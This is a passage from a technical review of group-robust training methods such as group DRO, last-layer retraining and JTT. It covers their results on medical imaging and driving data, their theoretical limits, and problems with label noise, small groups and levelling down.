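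GEORGE, the clustering procedure by Sohoni and colleagues, trains a second network by group DRO, with the clusters as groups. A developer can also cluster the validation set and select the model by its performance on the worst cluster. This removes the need for group labels, but the result then depends on the quality of the clusters. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up only about 19% of the cluster that best matched them. That is nearly four times their share of all waterbirds, so extra weight on this cluster should help them somewhat, but about four-fifths of that weight would go to waterbirds on water, which don't need it.

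### Keeping the weights from collapsing

The weights in the worked example settled at 0.60 and 0.40 because the model could make the two losses equal. Suppose instead that group B consists of blurred scans with unreliable labels, so that its loss is 1.5 + (1 − θ)² and can't fall below 1.5. Even at that minimum, B has a higher loss than A, so group DRO moves all the weight to B. The loss on A rises from 0.2 to 1.2, while the loss on B falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

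One remedy is to penalise unequal weights. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal. If the penalty applies when the weights are chosen, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_g/α). For losses of 0.2 and 1.0, this gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69 with α = 1, and 0.17 and 0.83 with α = 0.5. Group A keeps some weight however long the losses stay at those values. A very large α makes the weights equal, which amounts to group reweighting.

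It is doubtful whether the penalty worked this way in the paper's experiments. The formulas add it to the network's loss but update the group weights by the ordinary rule. Because the penalty depends only on the group weights, it would not affect the network's gradient, and changing α would change nothing. The code may differ from the formulas, but the results don't show whether the penalty had an effect. In lung disease classification, the average score for men and women was 0.804 with no penalty, 0.759 at α = 0.1, 0.815 at α = 0.5 and 0.787 at α = 1. These differences could easily be random variation between training runs, especially as the smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training scans.

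The researchers' version of the weight update may also disadvantage such a small group, because it treats any group absent from a batch as having a loss of zero. With random batches of eight from 734 scans, a group of five scans would appear in about 5% of batches, and a group of 125 in about 77%. If the small group had a loss of 2.0 and the large one 0.3, the large group's weight would still grow about twice as fast. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this problem by picking groups with equal probability.

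Another remedy is to compare each group with the best result it could achieve. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, minimise the largest excess loss,

min_θ max_g [L_g(θ) − L_g*],

where L_g* is the lowest loss that the model class can reach on group g. In the example with blurred scans, L_g* is 0.2 for A and 1.5 for B. The excess losses are equal at θ = 0.5, where A has a loss of 0.45 and B of 1.75. The worst loss is higher than the 1.5 under ordinary group DRO, but A is far better off than at 1.2. Whether that is the right trade depends on what happens to the patients in B. If the clinic can rescan them or send them to a specialist, it seems sensible to stop sacrificing A for a small gain.

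The lowest achievable loss for each group is unknown, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by training and testing models on each group separately. An estimate that is too high would understate a group's excess loss and give the group too little weight, so they lower each estimate by a margin that is larger for small groups. The extra training adds computation, and the estimate will be poor for a group with very few cases.

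### Choosing a method

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for model selection | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced subsampling | All cases | Validation set | Usually less than ERM | As a first attempt, if the smallest group has enough cases to train on |
| Group reweighting | All cases | Validation set | About the same as ERM | When subsampling would discard too much, and there is time to tune regularisation |
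| Group DRO | All cases | Validation set | Slightly more than ERM, plus tuning | When some groups are harder than others, or the shortcut is mild |
| DFR | A small balanced set | Part of the same set | Minutes, given a trained network | When a network already exists and group labels are scarce |
| JTT | None | Validation set | About twice ERM | When only the validation set has group labels and class balancing has failed |
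| GEORGE | None | None, if clusters stand in for them | Two training runs and clustering | When nobody knows which groups matter |

All of these methods need access to the network. DFR needs the least, because the developer of a commercial product could supply the features and let a hospital fit the last layer to its own labelled cases.

The size of the smallest group often narrows the choice of method further. If the lung-disease dataset had eight groups and only five scans in the smallest, balanced subsampling would leave 40 of its 734 scans, too few to train on. Reweighting and group DRO would use all 734, but the model would still have only five examples showing what the disease looks like in the smallest group, so collecting more scans would be the better fix.

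## What group-robust training has achieved on medical images and driving data

Group-robust training has produced large gains on benchmark photographs of birds and celebrities. Its gains on medical images have been smaller, and several comparisons with ordinary training found no gain. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied last-layer retraining to both kinds of image in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

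| Dataset | Measure for the worst group | ERM | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Accuracy | 68.9% ± 2.0 | 91.1% ± 0.8 |
| CelebA | Accuracy | 44.0% ± 2.1 | 89.4% ± 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.688 ± 0.002 | 0.716 ± 0.005 |

An AUC isn't directly comparable with an accuracy, but 0.716 is still a poor result for a diagnostic model.

### Chest X-rays with and without drains

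The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, and pneumothorax models trained on that dataset had learned to rely on chest drains. Izmailov and colleagues calculated two AUCs, one for separating images without a pneumothorax from images with a drained one, and the other for separating them from images with an undrained one. They reported the lower AUC. They fitted the new last layer to 10,714 validation images without a pneumothorax, 300 with a drained one and 204 with an undrained one.

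The dataset had drain labels only for patients with a pneumothorax, so the groups couldn't be balanced as the method normally requires. Using all the validation images worked best. The test images have the same gap in their labels, so the result can't show whether the model raises false alarms for patients who have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung.

Giving the two classes equal weight during training, a simpler change that used no drain labels, did nearly as well, raising the AUC to 0.713 ± 0.011. Adding last-layer retraining raised it to 0.725 ± 0.001. The researchers describe the gains from retraining as smaller and less consistent on this dataset than on the others. They did not test group DRO here because the training images had no drain labels.

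### Skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the same method on a skin-lesion model. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group, they added patches to malignant images in the validation and test sets. They retrained the last layer on 240 validation images, 60 from each group. The table gives accuracy over five runs.

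| Group | ERM | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% ± 1.4 | 85.8% ± 1.8 |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% ± 5.2 | 98.6% ± 0.7 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% ± 0.8 | 77.7% ± 2.4 |
| Benign, patch | 100% ± 0.0 | 95.8% ± 1.4 |
| All images | 90.1% ± 0.8 | 87.4% ± 1.3 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%. This is less than the 21-point gain that Le and colleagues highlight for malignant lesions without a patch, because benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group.

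Much of this gain looks like the effect of a lower threshold. Among lesions without a patch, the retrained model found more cancers, but its false alarm rate on benign lesions rose from 5.7% to 22.3%. Average accuracy across the malignant and benign groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The training set contained more than seven benign images for each malignant one, which would bias an ordinary model towards predicting "benign". Fitting a new layer to equal numbers of each would correct that bias even if the patches caused no problem. A clinic might therefore get a similar result by lowering the old model's operating threshold, but Le and colleagues did not test this.

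The ordinary model was also about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without an added patch, so the patches don't explain why it missed so many cancers. After retraining, it was 13 points more accurate on the lesions with a patch. The new layer may have learned to recognise the artificial patches, since only malignant images had them.

GEORGE finds clusters and uses them as the groups for group DRO. It raised worst-group accuracy by about 13 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA but did not help with skin lesions. Sohoni and colleagues compared it with ERM and with group DRO trained on the true subgroup labels. In the first two rows of the table, the AUC counts only the benign lesions in that subgroup.

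| Benign lesions included | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those without a patch | 0.922 ± 0.003 | 0.912 ± 0.005 | 0.923 ± 0.003 |
| Those that needed a biopsy | 0.875 ± 0.005 | 0.876 ± 0.006 | 0.875 ± 0.004 |
| All | 0.957 ± 0.002 | 0.927 ± 0.008 | 0.933 ± 0.005 |

Poor clusters can't explain this result, because group DRO did no better with the correct labels. Model selection doesn't explain it either, because choosing when to stop training by performance on the true worst group changed the subgroup AUCs for ERM and GEORGE by at most 0.005. Biopsied lesions made up 23% of the benign images, so they were probably hard to classify because they looked like cancer, not because there were too few of them.

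The lower overall AUC is not necessarily worse for patients, because relying on the patches artificially raises a model's AUC.

### CT scans from four centres

In a 2026 study, Johnny and colleagues reported better results from group DRO with a penalty on unequal group weights. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 in CT scans from four centres, treating each centre as a group. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive findings that are correct. The table gives the average F1 across both classes and all four centres, on 308 validation scans.

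| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Weighted loss | 0.804 |
| Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult cases | 0.827 |
| Group DRO, no penalty | 0.817 |
| Group DRO, penalty of 0.1 | 0.824 |
| Group DRO, penalty of 0.3 | 0.726 |
| Group DRO, penalty of 0.5 | 0.835 |

The best group DRO model beat focal loss by 0.008. The scores for each centre imply a difference of about three scans out of 308. Johnny and colleagues chose the penalty using the same scans they used to compute the final score, and they did not report the spread between runs. The drop to 0.726 at a penalty of 0.3 suggests the spread may be large.

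One centre had no COVID-19 cases in the validation set, so every method's F1 for COVID-19 there had to be zero. The study reports this as a failure to detect COVID-19 and attributes it to a difference in scanners or imaging protocols, but the zero is not evidence of a failure under distribution shift. Judging by the centre's scores, the best model classified 43 of the 45 scans there correctly.

The missing cases also cast doubt on the study's claim to have beaten earlier entries in a public challenge by 0.059. With no COVID-19 cases, the highest possible score at this centre was 0.5, but one of those entries scored 0.512 there, so its score must come from different scans or a different calculation.

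In the lung-disease task, the groups combined sex and diagnosis, and the smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans. The F1 for this group was 0.46 with focal loss. Group DRO raised it to 0.53 without a penalty and 0.64 at a penalty of 0.5, but lowered it to between 0.32 and 0.38 at the other three penalties. Group DRO beat focal loss at only two of the five settings, which is weak evidence that it helps.

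### A hospital that supplied no training images

Koh and colleagues tested group DRO, with the training hospitals as groups, on the Camelyon17 tumour-detection task, where ordinary training (ERM) loses more than 20 points of accuracy at the unseen hospital. They also tested CORAL, which tries to make a model's features consistent across hospitals, and IRM, which tries to make the relation between features and label consistent. All three methods performed about as well as ERM or worse.

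Including some of the unseen hospital's slides in training significantly raised accuracy on its remaining slides, so the lower accuracy there wasn't only because its slides were harder.

A small gain would have been hard to detect on this benchmark. Accuracy at the unseen hospital varies between training runs with a standard deviation of about six points. With ten runs of each method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 6 × √(2/10), or 2.7 points, so a real improvement of three points could easily be missed. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on most of their other datasets. They found that some networks did well at both the training hospitals and the unseen one, but they could not reliably identify those networks from the training and validation data.

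### Gaps between age, sex and race groups

Other studies have tested methods for reducing the fairness gap, the difference in a model's error rate between two groups of patients. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets. The methods designed to reduce unfairness did not do significantly better than ERM, either on data from the same source as the training data or on data from elsewhere.

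Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, had more success on data similar to the training data. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a pneumothorax or the absence of any finding. The groups were defined by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. For each task and type of group, they trained six algorithms with 12 combinations of settings and three random seeds. They stopped training when the worst group's AUC stopped improving on the validation set.

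The algorithms included ERM, group DRO, balanced resampling and domain-adversarial training (DANN). DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and trains the first network to make those predictions inaccurate.

For the three diseases, the fairness gap was the difference between patient groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. For "no finding", it was the difference in the share of ill patients the model wrongly called healthy. With ERM, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some networks trained with group DRO or DANN closed this gap at a similar overall AUC.

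The results were similar for retinal photographs, where ERM's miss rate differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80. For skin lesions, the gaps were already under two points, so there was little to fix.

Closing the gap made other results worse. In the "no finding" task, networks with smaller gaps in error rate between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85), so the same predicted probability would correspond to different actual chances of "no finding" in young and old patients. Some such conflict is unavoidable because an imperfect model can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration in groups with different rates of disease. Fairer networks also had lower average precision, which is the share of positive predictions that are correct, averaged across thresholds.

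### How the selection rule changes the ranking

These two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues plotted all their trained networks and looked at those with the smallest gap for a given AUC. These networks show what a method can achieve with the best settings and a favourable random seed, but a developer needs a rule for finding one. Zong and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the final model and found that the choice could significantly affect fairness.

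Izmailov and colleagues measured the size of this effect on the standard benchmarks by comparing the network at the end of training with the checkpoint, or saved version, that had the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images, over three runs.

| Method | Waterbirds, end of training | Waterbirds, best checkpoint | CelebA, end of training | CelebA, best checkpoint |
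|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% ± 2.0 | – | 44.0% ± 2.1 | – |
| Group reweighting | 67.7% ± 0.7 | 77.4% ± 0.0 | 49.1% ± 0.9 | 83.7% ± 0.7 |
| Group DRO | 68.5% ± 6.0 | 90.7% ± 0.6 | 66.3% ± 7.8 | 90.6% ± 1.6 |

The three methods were indistinguishable at the end of training on Waterbirds. Group DRO's best checkpoint was about 22 points ahead of the final ERM network, but this comparison is partly unfair to ERM, because its checkpoint was not chosen in the same way and it does much better with wider tuning.

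Last-layer retraining also removed most of group DRO's advantage. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 91.1% after retraining, compared with 89.9% for the best group DRO checkpoint. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO had mainly improved how the last layer weights features, not the features themselves.

### From one hospital to the next

Yang and colleagues tested their Boston networks on five outside datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but those with a smaller fairness gap in Boston didn't consistently have a smaller gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and type of group, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.5 or higher in eight, weakly positive in three and negative in five.

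For detecting fluid around the lung, compared across age groups, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap on outside data was 0.98, so reducing the gap in Boston would probably have helped elsewhere. For pneumothorax and groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside data.

The gap can change because a shift harms one group more than another. If e_A and e_B are the error rates of two groups, then

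new gap = old gap + (change in e_A) − (change in e_B).

Yang and colleagues trained an ERM model on X-rays from Stanford and tested it on X-rays from Boston. At Stanford, the rate at which it wrongly labeled ill patients healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between women and men. In Boston, this rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Fairness training at Stanford had almost no gap to remove, so to narrow the gap in Boston, it would have had to make the model less sensitive to the change from Stanford to Boston X-rays.

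A developer usually must choose a model before seeing data from the next hospital. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight selection rules that used only data from the original source. They first discarded networks whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model. They then applied each rule in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and type of group, and compared the chosen network's gap with the smallest gap any of the networks achieved there.

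Choosing the network whose features revealed the least about a patient's group led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data. The researchers measured how much the features revealed by training a simple classifier to predict the group from each network's fixed features. When they chose each algorithm's fairest network on the original data, DANN, which removes group information during training, also had the smallest average gap on outside data of the six algorithms.

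One plausible explanation is that a network can use age as a shortcut and still reach equal error rates at one hospital, if the errors the shortcut causes happen to cancel out there. They may not cancel out at a hospital with different patients. A network with little information about age can rely less on this shortcut.

The finding is useful, but the published p-values overstate how certain it is. The p-value for the comparison between choosing the least revealing features and choosing the smallest gap is about 10⁻⁹³. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't produce a value that small. The test appears to have been applied to 1,000 random resamples of those results. If so, more resamples would have made the p-value even smaller without adding evidence.

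The outside evidence on racial gaps comes from one dataset, because the other four did not include race. Yang and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the original threshold could see a different gap.

### Driving models

The practical tasks compared above all use medical images, so the results don't measure how much these methods would help a driving system. A satellite-image task in Izmailov and colleagues' study is closer to the problem of a company with many driving recordings from one region and few from another. The task is to identify how people use a building or piece of land, and the groups are regions of the world. Europe supplied 45% of the training images and Africa 2%.

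| Method | Accuracy in the worst region |
|---|---|
| ERM | 31.4% ± 0.7 |
| Group reweighting | 31.2% ± 0.1 |
| Group DRO, best checkpoint | 33.1% |
| ERM with last-layer retraining | 41.6% ± 0.6 |

Group reweighting did not help, and group DRO's small gain was reported without the variation between runs. Last-layer retraining gained ten points, but it used validation images from 2016 and 2017, the same period as the test images, while the original training images were older. The gain may therefore come partly from using newer images, not just from using equal numbers for each region. For a driving company, this suggests that adding a small set of recent local recordings could help more than giving old ones extra weight, though results on satellite images are only weak evidence about car camera recordings.

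Performance doesn't always differ between places or conditions, so a driving team should first check whether it does. If there is a gap, the team can often form groups from the recorded time and place of each drive, without labeling images.

A team building a pedestrian detector could train networks with ERM, balanced sampling and group DRO, using day, night and fog as groups and choosing checkpoints by the same rule for all three methods. Repeating the comparison in a city that supplied no training data would show whether any gain holds under a domain shift.

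### Results by type of shift

The gains are clearest in tests where the training data included every group or hospital. The table includes a satellite-image result that combines both types of shift.

| Type of shift | Data and groups | Method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Chest X-rays, drains | Last-layer retraining | AUC up by 0.028 | Izmailov and colleagues |
| Subpopulation | Skin lesions, patches | Last-layer retraining | Worst group up by 13 points, with more false alarms | Le and colleagues |
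| Subpopulation | Skin lesions, patches and biopsies | GEORGE, group DRO | No gain | Sohoni and colleagues |
| Subpopulation | CT scans, centres or sex and diagnosis | Group DRO with a penalty | Unclear | Johnny and colleagues |
| Subpopulation | Chest X-rays, age, sex and race | Group DRO, DANN | Smaller gaps at a similar AUC | Yang and colleagues |
| Subpopulation | Ten medical datasets, patient groups | Several fairness methods | No significant gain | Zong and colleagues |
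| Domain | Tissue slides, unseen hospital | Group DRO, CORAL, IRM | No gain | Koh and colleagues |
| Domain | Medical images from outside sources | Several fairness methods | No significant gain | Zong and colleagues |
| Domain | Chest X-rays from outside sources | Group DRO, DANN and others | Fairness transferred inconsistently, and DANN did best on average | Yang and colleagues |
| Both | Satellite images, regions and later years | Last-layer retraining | Worst region up by 10 points, partly from newer images | Izmailov and colleagues |

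## What group-robust training cannot fix

Group-robust training has worked best when the training data included every group in the test data, because group DRO limits a model's loss on new mixtures of the training groups but not on populations that include cases from outside those groups.

### The mixture guarantee

Take a finished model, and let L_g be its expected loss on group g. Suppose a new population draws a share q_g of its cases from each training group, the shares add up to 1, and the cases within each group look as they did before. The model's expected loss on this population is then

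Σ_g q_g L_g ≤ Σ_g q_g (max_h L_h) = max_h L_h.

The first step holds because no group's loss exceeds the largest one, and the second because the shares add up to 1. The limit applies to any model, including one trained by ERM, but group DRO lowers it.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.1 at hospital A and 0.3 at hospital B. If a share q of patients comes from A and the rest from B, the average loss is 0.1q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 − 0.2q, which never exceeds 0.3. Hospital C has a scanner that neither A nor B uses, so its images are not a mixture of theirs and the 0.3 limit does not apply. Even if 80% of C's images resemble B's and have an average loss of 0.3, the model could give the correct label a probability of only 2% on the rest. The loss on those images would be about 4, and the average at C would be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.04. More confident mistakes would raise it further.

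The proof also works for error rates, because they are averages over cases. It doesn't work for the AUC, which compares pairs of patients, including pairs from different hospitals. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.9 at each of two hospitals of equal size and prevalence, but gives every patient at the first a higher score than any patient at the second. The AUC for all patients together is 0.7.

Sagawa and colleagues chose mixtures of known groups because training against every distribution within some distance of the data, though it covers more shifts, can make a model too pessimistic by preparing it for implausible ones. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise that lets each group's distribution move a limited distance and trains for the worst mixture of the resulting distributions.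 If moving a case by one unit changes the loss by at most K, a hospital at distance d from some mixture has a loss of at most max_g L_g + Kd, where L_g is the loss on group g.

This is a partial answer for hospital C. But nobody can measure d before C supplies images, and K can be very large for a neural network. The paper tests its method on financial data, so its value for scans is unknown.

### From training loss to true loss

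The proof uses each group's true loss, but developers minimise the loss on their training cases. Suppose the training losses are 0.1 at A and 0.3 at B, and the true losses are higher by 0.25 at A and 0.02 at B. The true losses are then 0.35 at A and 0.32 at B, so the limit rises to 0.35 and A becomes the worst group.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on this gap. For a loss between 0 and 1 and m groups, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group satisfies

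true loss ≤ training loss + √[(KL + ln(m/δ)) / (2n_g)],

where n_g is the number of training cases in the group. KL measures how far training has moved the model from a starting point fixed before anyone saw the data. (Strictly, the result concerns the average loss over a distribution of models.)

Even when KL is zero, its most favourable value, the added term at 95% confidence is 0.20 for the smallest of the four Waterbirds groups (56 images) and 0.025 for the largest (3,498 images). For a group of five scans among eight groups, it is 0.71, which rules out very little. Real training makes KL larger, so the formula is more useful for showing how much group size matters than for certifying a model.

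### Groups that nobody named

Group DRO protects the groups that a model's developers have listed. Suppose the developers have listed groups A and B, but not C, and can choose between two models. The figures are invented.

| Group | Share of cases | Error, model 1 | Error, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 8% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| C, not listed | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| All cases | 100% | 8.5% | 11% |

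ERM would choose model 1, which has the lower average error. Group DRO would choose model 2, because its worst error on A and B is 12%, compared with 20% for model 1. That choice would raise the worst error in the whole population from 20% to 30%.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved more generally that any population with at least two groups contains one that causes a problem for group DRO when it is left out. Either the ERM model is already optimal for the worst of the remaining groups, so group DRO can't improve on it there, or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group, or both. The proof doesn't imply that leaving out a group always harms it.

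Developers can search for hidden groups or use a method that doesn't need them. But many "group-free" methods, including JTT, still need group labels for tuning. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore compared methods without using any group labels, choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class. Their own method, MARLA, finds the main directions along which poorly predicted cases vary in a trained network's features, and corrects the output only along those directions.

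MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It beat ERM by 0.9 and 6.1 percentage points on two non-image collections of hospital records, while JTT did substantially worse than ERM on one of them. These results are encouraging, but MARLA could still miss the right group in another dataset.

### What is provable without group labels

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can be guaranteed to distinguish shortcuts from features with a stable relation to the label if it uses only inputs and labels and makes no further assumptions. The paper's example has two yes-or-no features and data from two environments, which could be two hospitals. The table shows how often each feature matches the label under two different explanations of the same data.

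| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1, feature 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Explanation 1, feature 2 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Explanation 2, feature 1 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Explanation 2, feature 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Feature 1 is stable under the first explanation, and feature 2 under the second. Without the hospital labels, the two explanations produce identical data. Both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only feature 1 in 11.25%, only feature 2 in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given these data must treat both explanations alike, so it will rely on an unstable feature under at least one of them. With the hospital labels, the stable feature is easy to identify.

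Lin and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. For any data that such a process generates, they construct another process that produces the same data but has different stable features.

The same problem appeared in tests on coloured digits. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. EIIL, which infers groups, reached 67.2% accuracy on shifted data in the first dataset and 17.8% in the second, while ERM reached 14.5% and 80.1%. IRM, which was given the true groups, reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

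A method without group labels can still succeed if its assumptions fit the data. JTT, for example, assumes that its first network mostly learns the shortcut, which the data alone can't confirm. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) likewise finds that inferred groups guarantee robustness only under additional assumptions. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), two methods for graph data failed to recover the true environments and did worse than ERM.

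The best response to the theorem is to add information. Lin and colleagues infer groups from records such as the time or place of each observation, and derive the conditions under which this works. Hospitals and driving companies usually keep such records, but the records help only if the shortcut's reliability varies with something in them. A small validation set with group labels also adds information that the theorem assumes is missing, though someone must know which groups to label.

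### Small groups and their intersections

Giving more weight to a group's few scans doesn't add data from new patients. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) illustrates this with three groups of 499, 499 and two training cases. The correct rule differed slightly between groups, and the middle group's rule was the best compromise. Group DRO gave about half its weight to the group of two, and its worst-group loss on test data was 0.77.

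Common gradient descent (CGD) favours the group whose training step most reduces the average loss across all groups. It reduced the worst-group loss to 0.59. A small group can therefore benefit from larger groups that resemble it, but not if the disease looks different in the small group.

Combining attributes quickly produces very small groups. Two sexes, four age bands, three racial groups and five scanners make 120 combinations, or 240 groups when each is split by whether the disease is present. A dataset of 10,000 images with a prevalence of 1% has only 100 images that show the disease, so at least 20 of the 120 groups with the disease are empty.

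The worst combination is also hard to identify. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined groups defined by race and sex in non-medical data. The worst group changed in 58.4% of cases between training runs that differed only in their random seed. A team that uses a single run to choose which group to collect more data for may be responding to random variation.

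Considering each attribute separately limits the number of groups. In the example, this gives 14 groups instead of 120, before counting disease. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes a method that could work this way. In each batch, it finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then adds a penalty for ranking ill and healthy patients wrongly in those groups.

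But good results for each attribute don't guarantee good results for their combinations. Suppose a model has these accuracies on four groups of equal size:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Women | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| All patients | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model is wrong for 40% of older men and younger women, but comparing its errors by age alone or by sex alone shows no difference. Developers therefore have to choose the important combinations in advance and collect enough cases of each.

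### Wrong labels within a group

Unreliable labels keep a group's loss high, so group DRO keeps giving that group more weight. If 20% of a group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the lowest average loss a model can reach without memorising the errors is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50, whereas the loss on a group with correct labels can get close to zero.

When Piratla and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in one of three groups, Group DRO put all its weight on that group. Its worst-group loss on test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for CGD.

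Errors spread over every group can do even more damage. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, randomly flipped 30% of training labels. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA. These drops are easy to explain if the wrong labels also determine the groups. In Waterbirds, about 1,050 landbirds on land would then join the group of waterbirds on land, which would keep only about 39 correctly labelled birds.

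Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, gives more weight to training images that resemble correctly labelled validation images of the same class, taken mainly from the small groups. It doesn't use the loss to choose the weights. With 30% of labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. When 60% of the labels were flipped in the small groups only, it was 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA.

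*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a small, carefully labelled set. Its method gave almost no weight to mislabelled images from the small groups. Money may therefore be better spent on having specialists label a few hundred images correctly than on labelling more groups in a large, unreliable dataset.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead gives extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can describe. This protects against random label errors because no simple rule picks them out. It may protect less well in hospital data, where errors can follow a rule, as when labelling software counts every mention of possible pneumonia as a positive case.

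Medical labels can be very inaccurate. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of the software that labelled the Boston X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, in which its F1 for "no finding" was only 54.3% against radiologists' labels. General methods for handling label errors may not help small groups. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), such methods kept the larger group's calibration stable when fewer than 25% of labels were wrong, but the smaller group's calibration suffered even at low error rates.

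### Missing information and changed labels

Suppose glare makes the camera image of a road with a stopped car identical to the image of an empty road. Let p be the probability that the system brakes when it receives this image. Its accuracy is p when the car is there and 1 − p when it isn't. The two add up to 1, so worst-group accuracy can't exceed 50%. Changing the groups' weights only trades missed cars for unnecessary braking, or the reverse.

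In medicine, a missing test or view can have a milder version of this effect. In their 2026 paper on excess loss, Konti and colleagues prove that adding a test never raises the lowest achievable loss for the same population, provided the model can ignore the test. A group without the test may therefore keep a high loss however much weight it gets. They propose comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group, which avoids wasting weight on such a group.

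In a test on breast density, using exams with different combinations of mammogram views, its worst-group loss was 1.05, against 2.44 to 3.69 for three other methods that handle missing views. But its worst-group accuracy was 62.2%, slightly below the 64.5% of the best of those methods, so the improvement was mainly in the predicted probabilities. The remedy is also unreliable for small groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients in a separate heart-disease dataset, the allowance for uncertainty cut the estimated best loss from 0.237 to 0.027, which would make the hospital appear to have much more room for improvement than the original estimate suggested.

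The 50% limit also applies when two countries require different answers to the same image, such as one of a person waiting at the kerb. A model without the country as an input will be wrong in at least one of them. The best fix is to add that input or to train a separate final layer for each country. Both options need correctly labelled examples from each country, and group weights can't supply the rules of a country missing from the training data.

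### Equality by making everyone worse

A developer can also narrow the gap between groups without helping the worse-off group, which is called levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses. If the model is 90% accurate for one group and 70% for another, tossing a coin for half the patients lowers these figures to 70% and 60%, which halves the gap but leaves both groups worse off.

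Zhang and colleagues found levelling down in real chest X-ray models. Three of their methods added a penalty for differences in predictions between patient groups. A strong enough penalty removed the gaps in sensitivity and specificity but made performance much worse for every group. Group DRO and the other methods that target the worst group did not aim to remove these gaps, but none of them did significantly better than balanced sampling.

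Setting separate thresholds to equalise error rates can have the same problem. If one group's images are harder to classify, matching its error rates may require accepting more errors in the other groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* reports that this kind of adjustment lowered both overall and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. The worst group was often a different one afterwards, so the figures don't show that every group lost accuracy.

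Group DRO doesn't directly reward leveling down, because making the better-off group worse doesn't lower the largest loss. But it also does nothing to protect that group, as the earlier example of the blurred scans showed.

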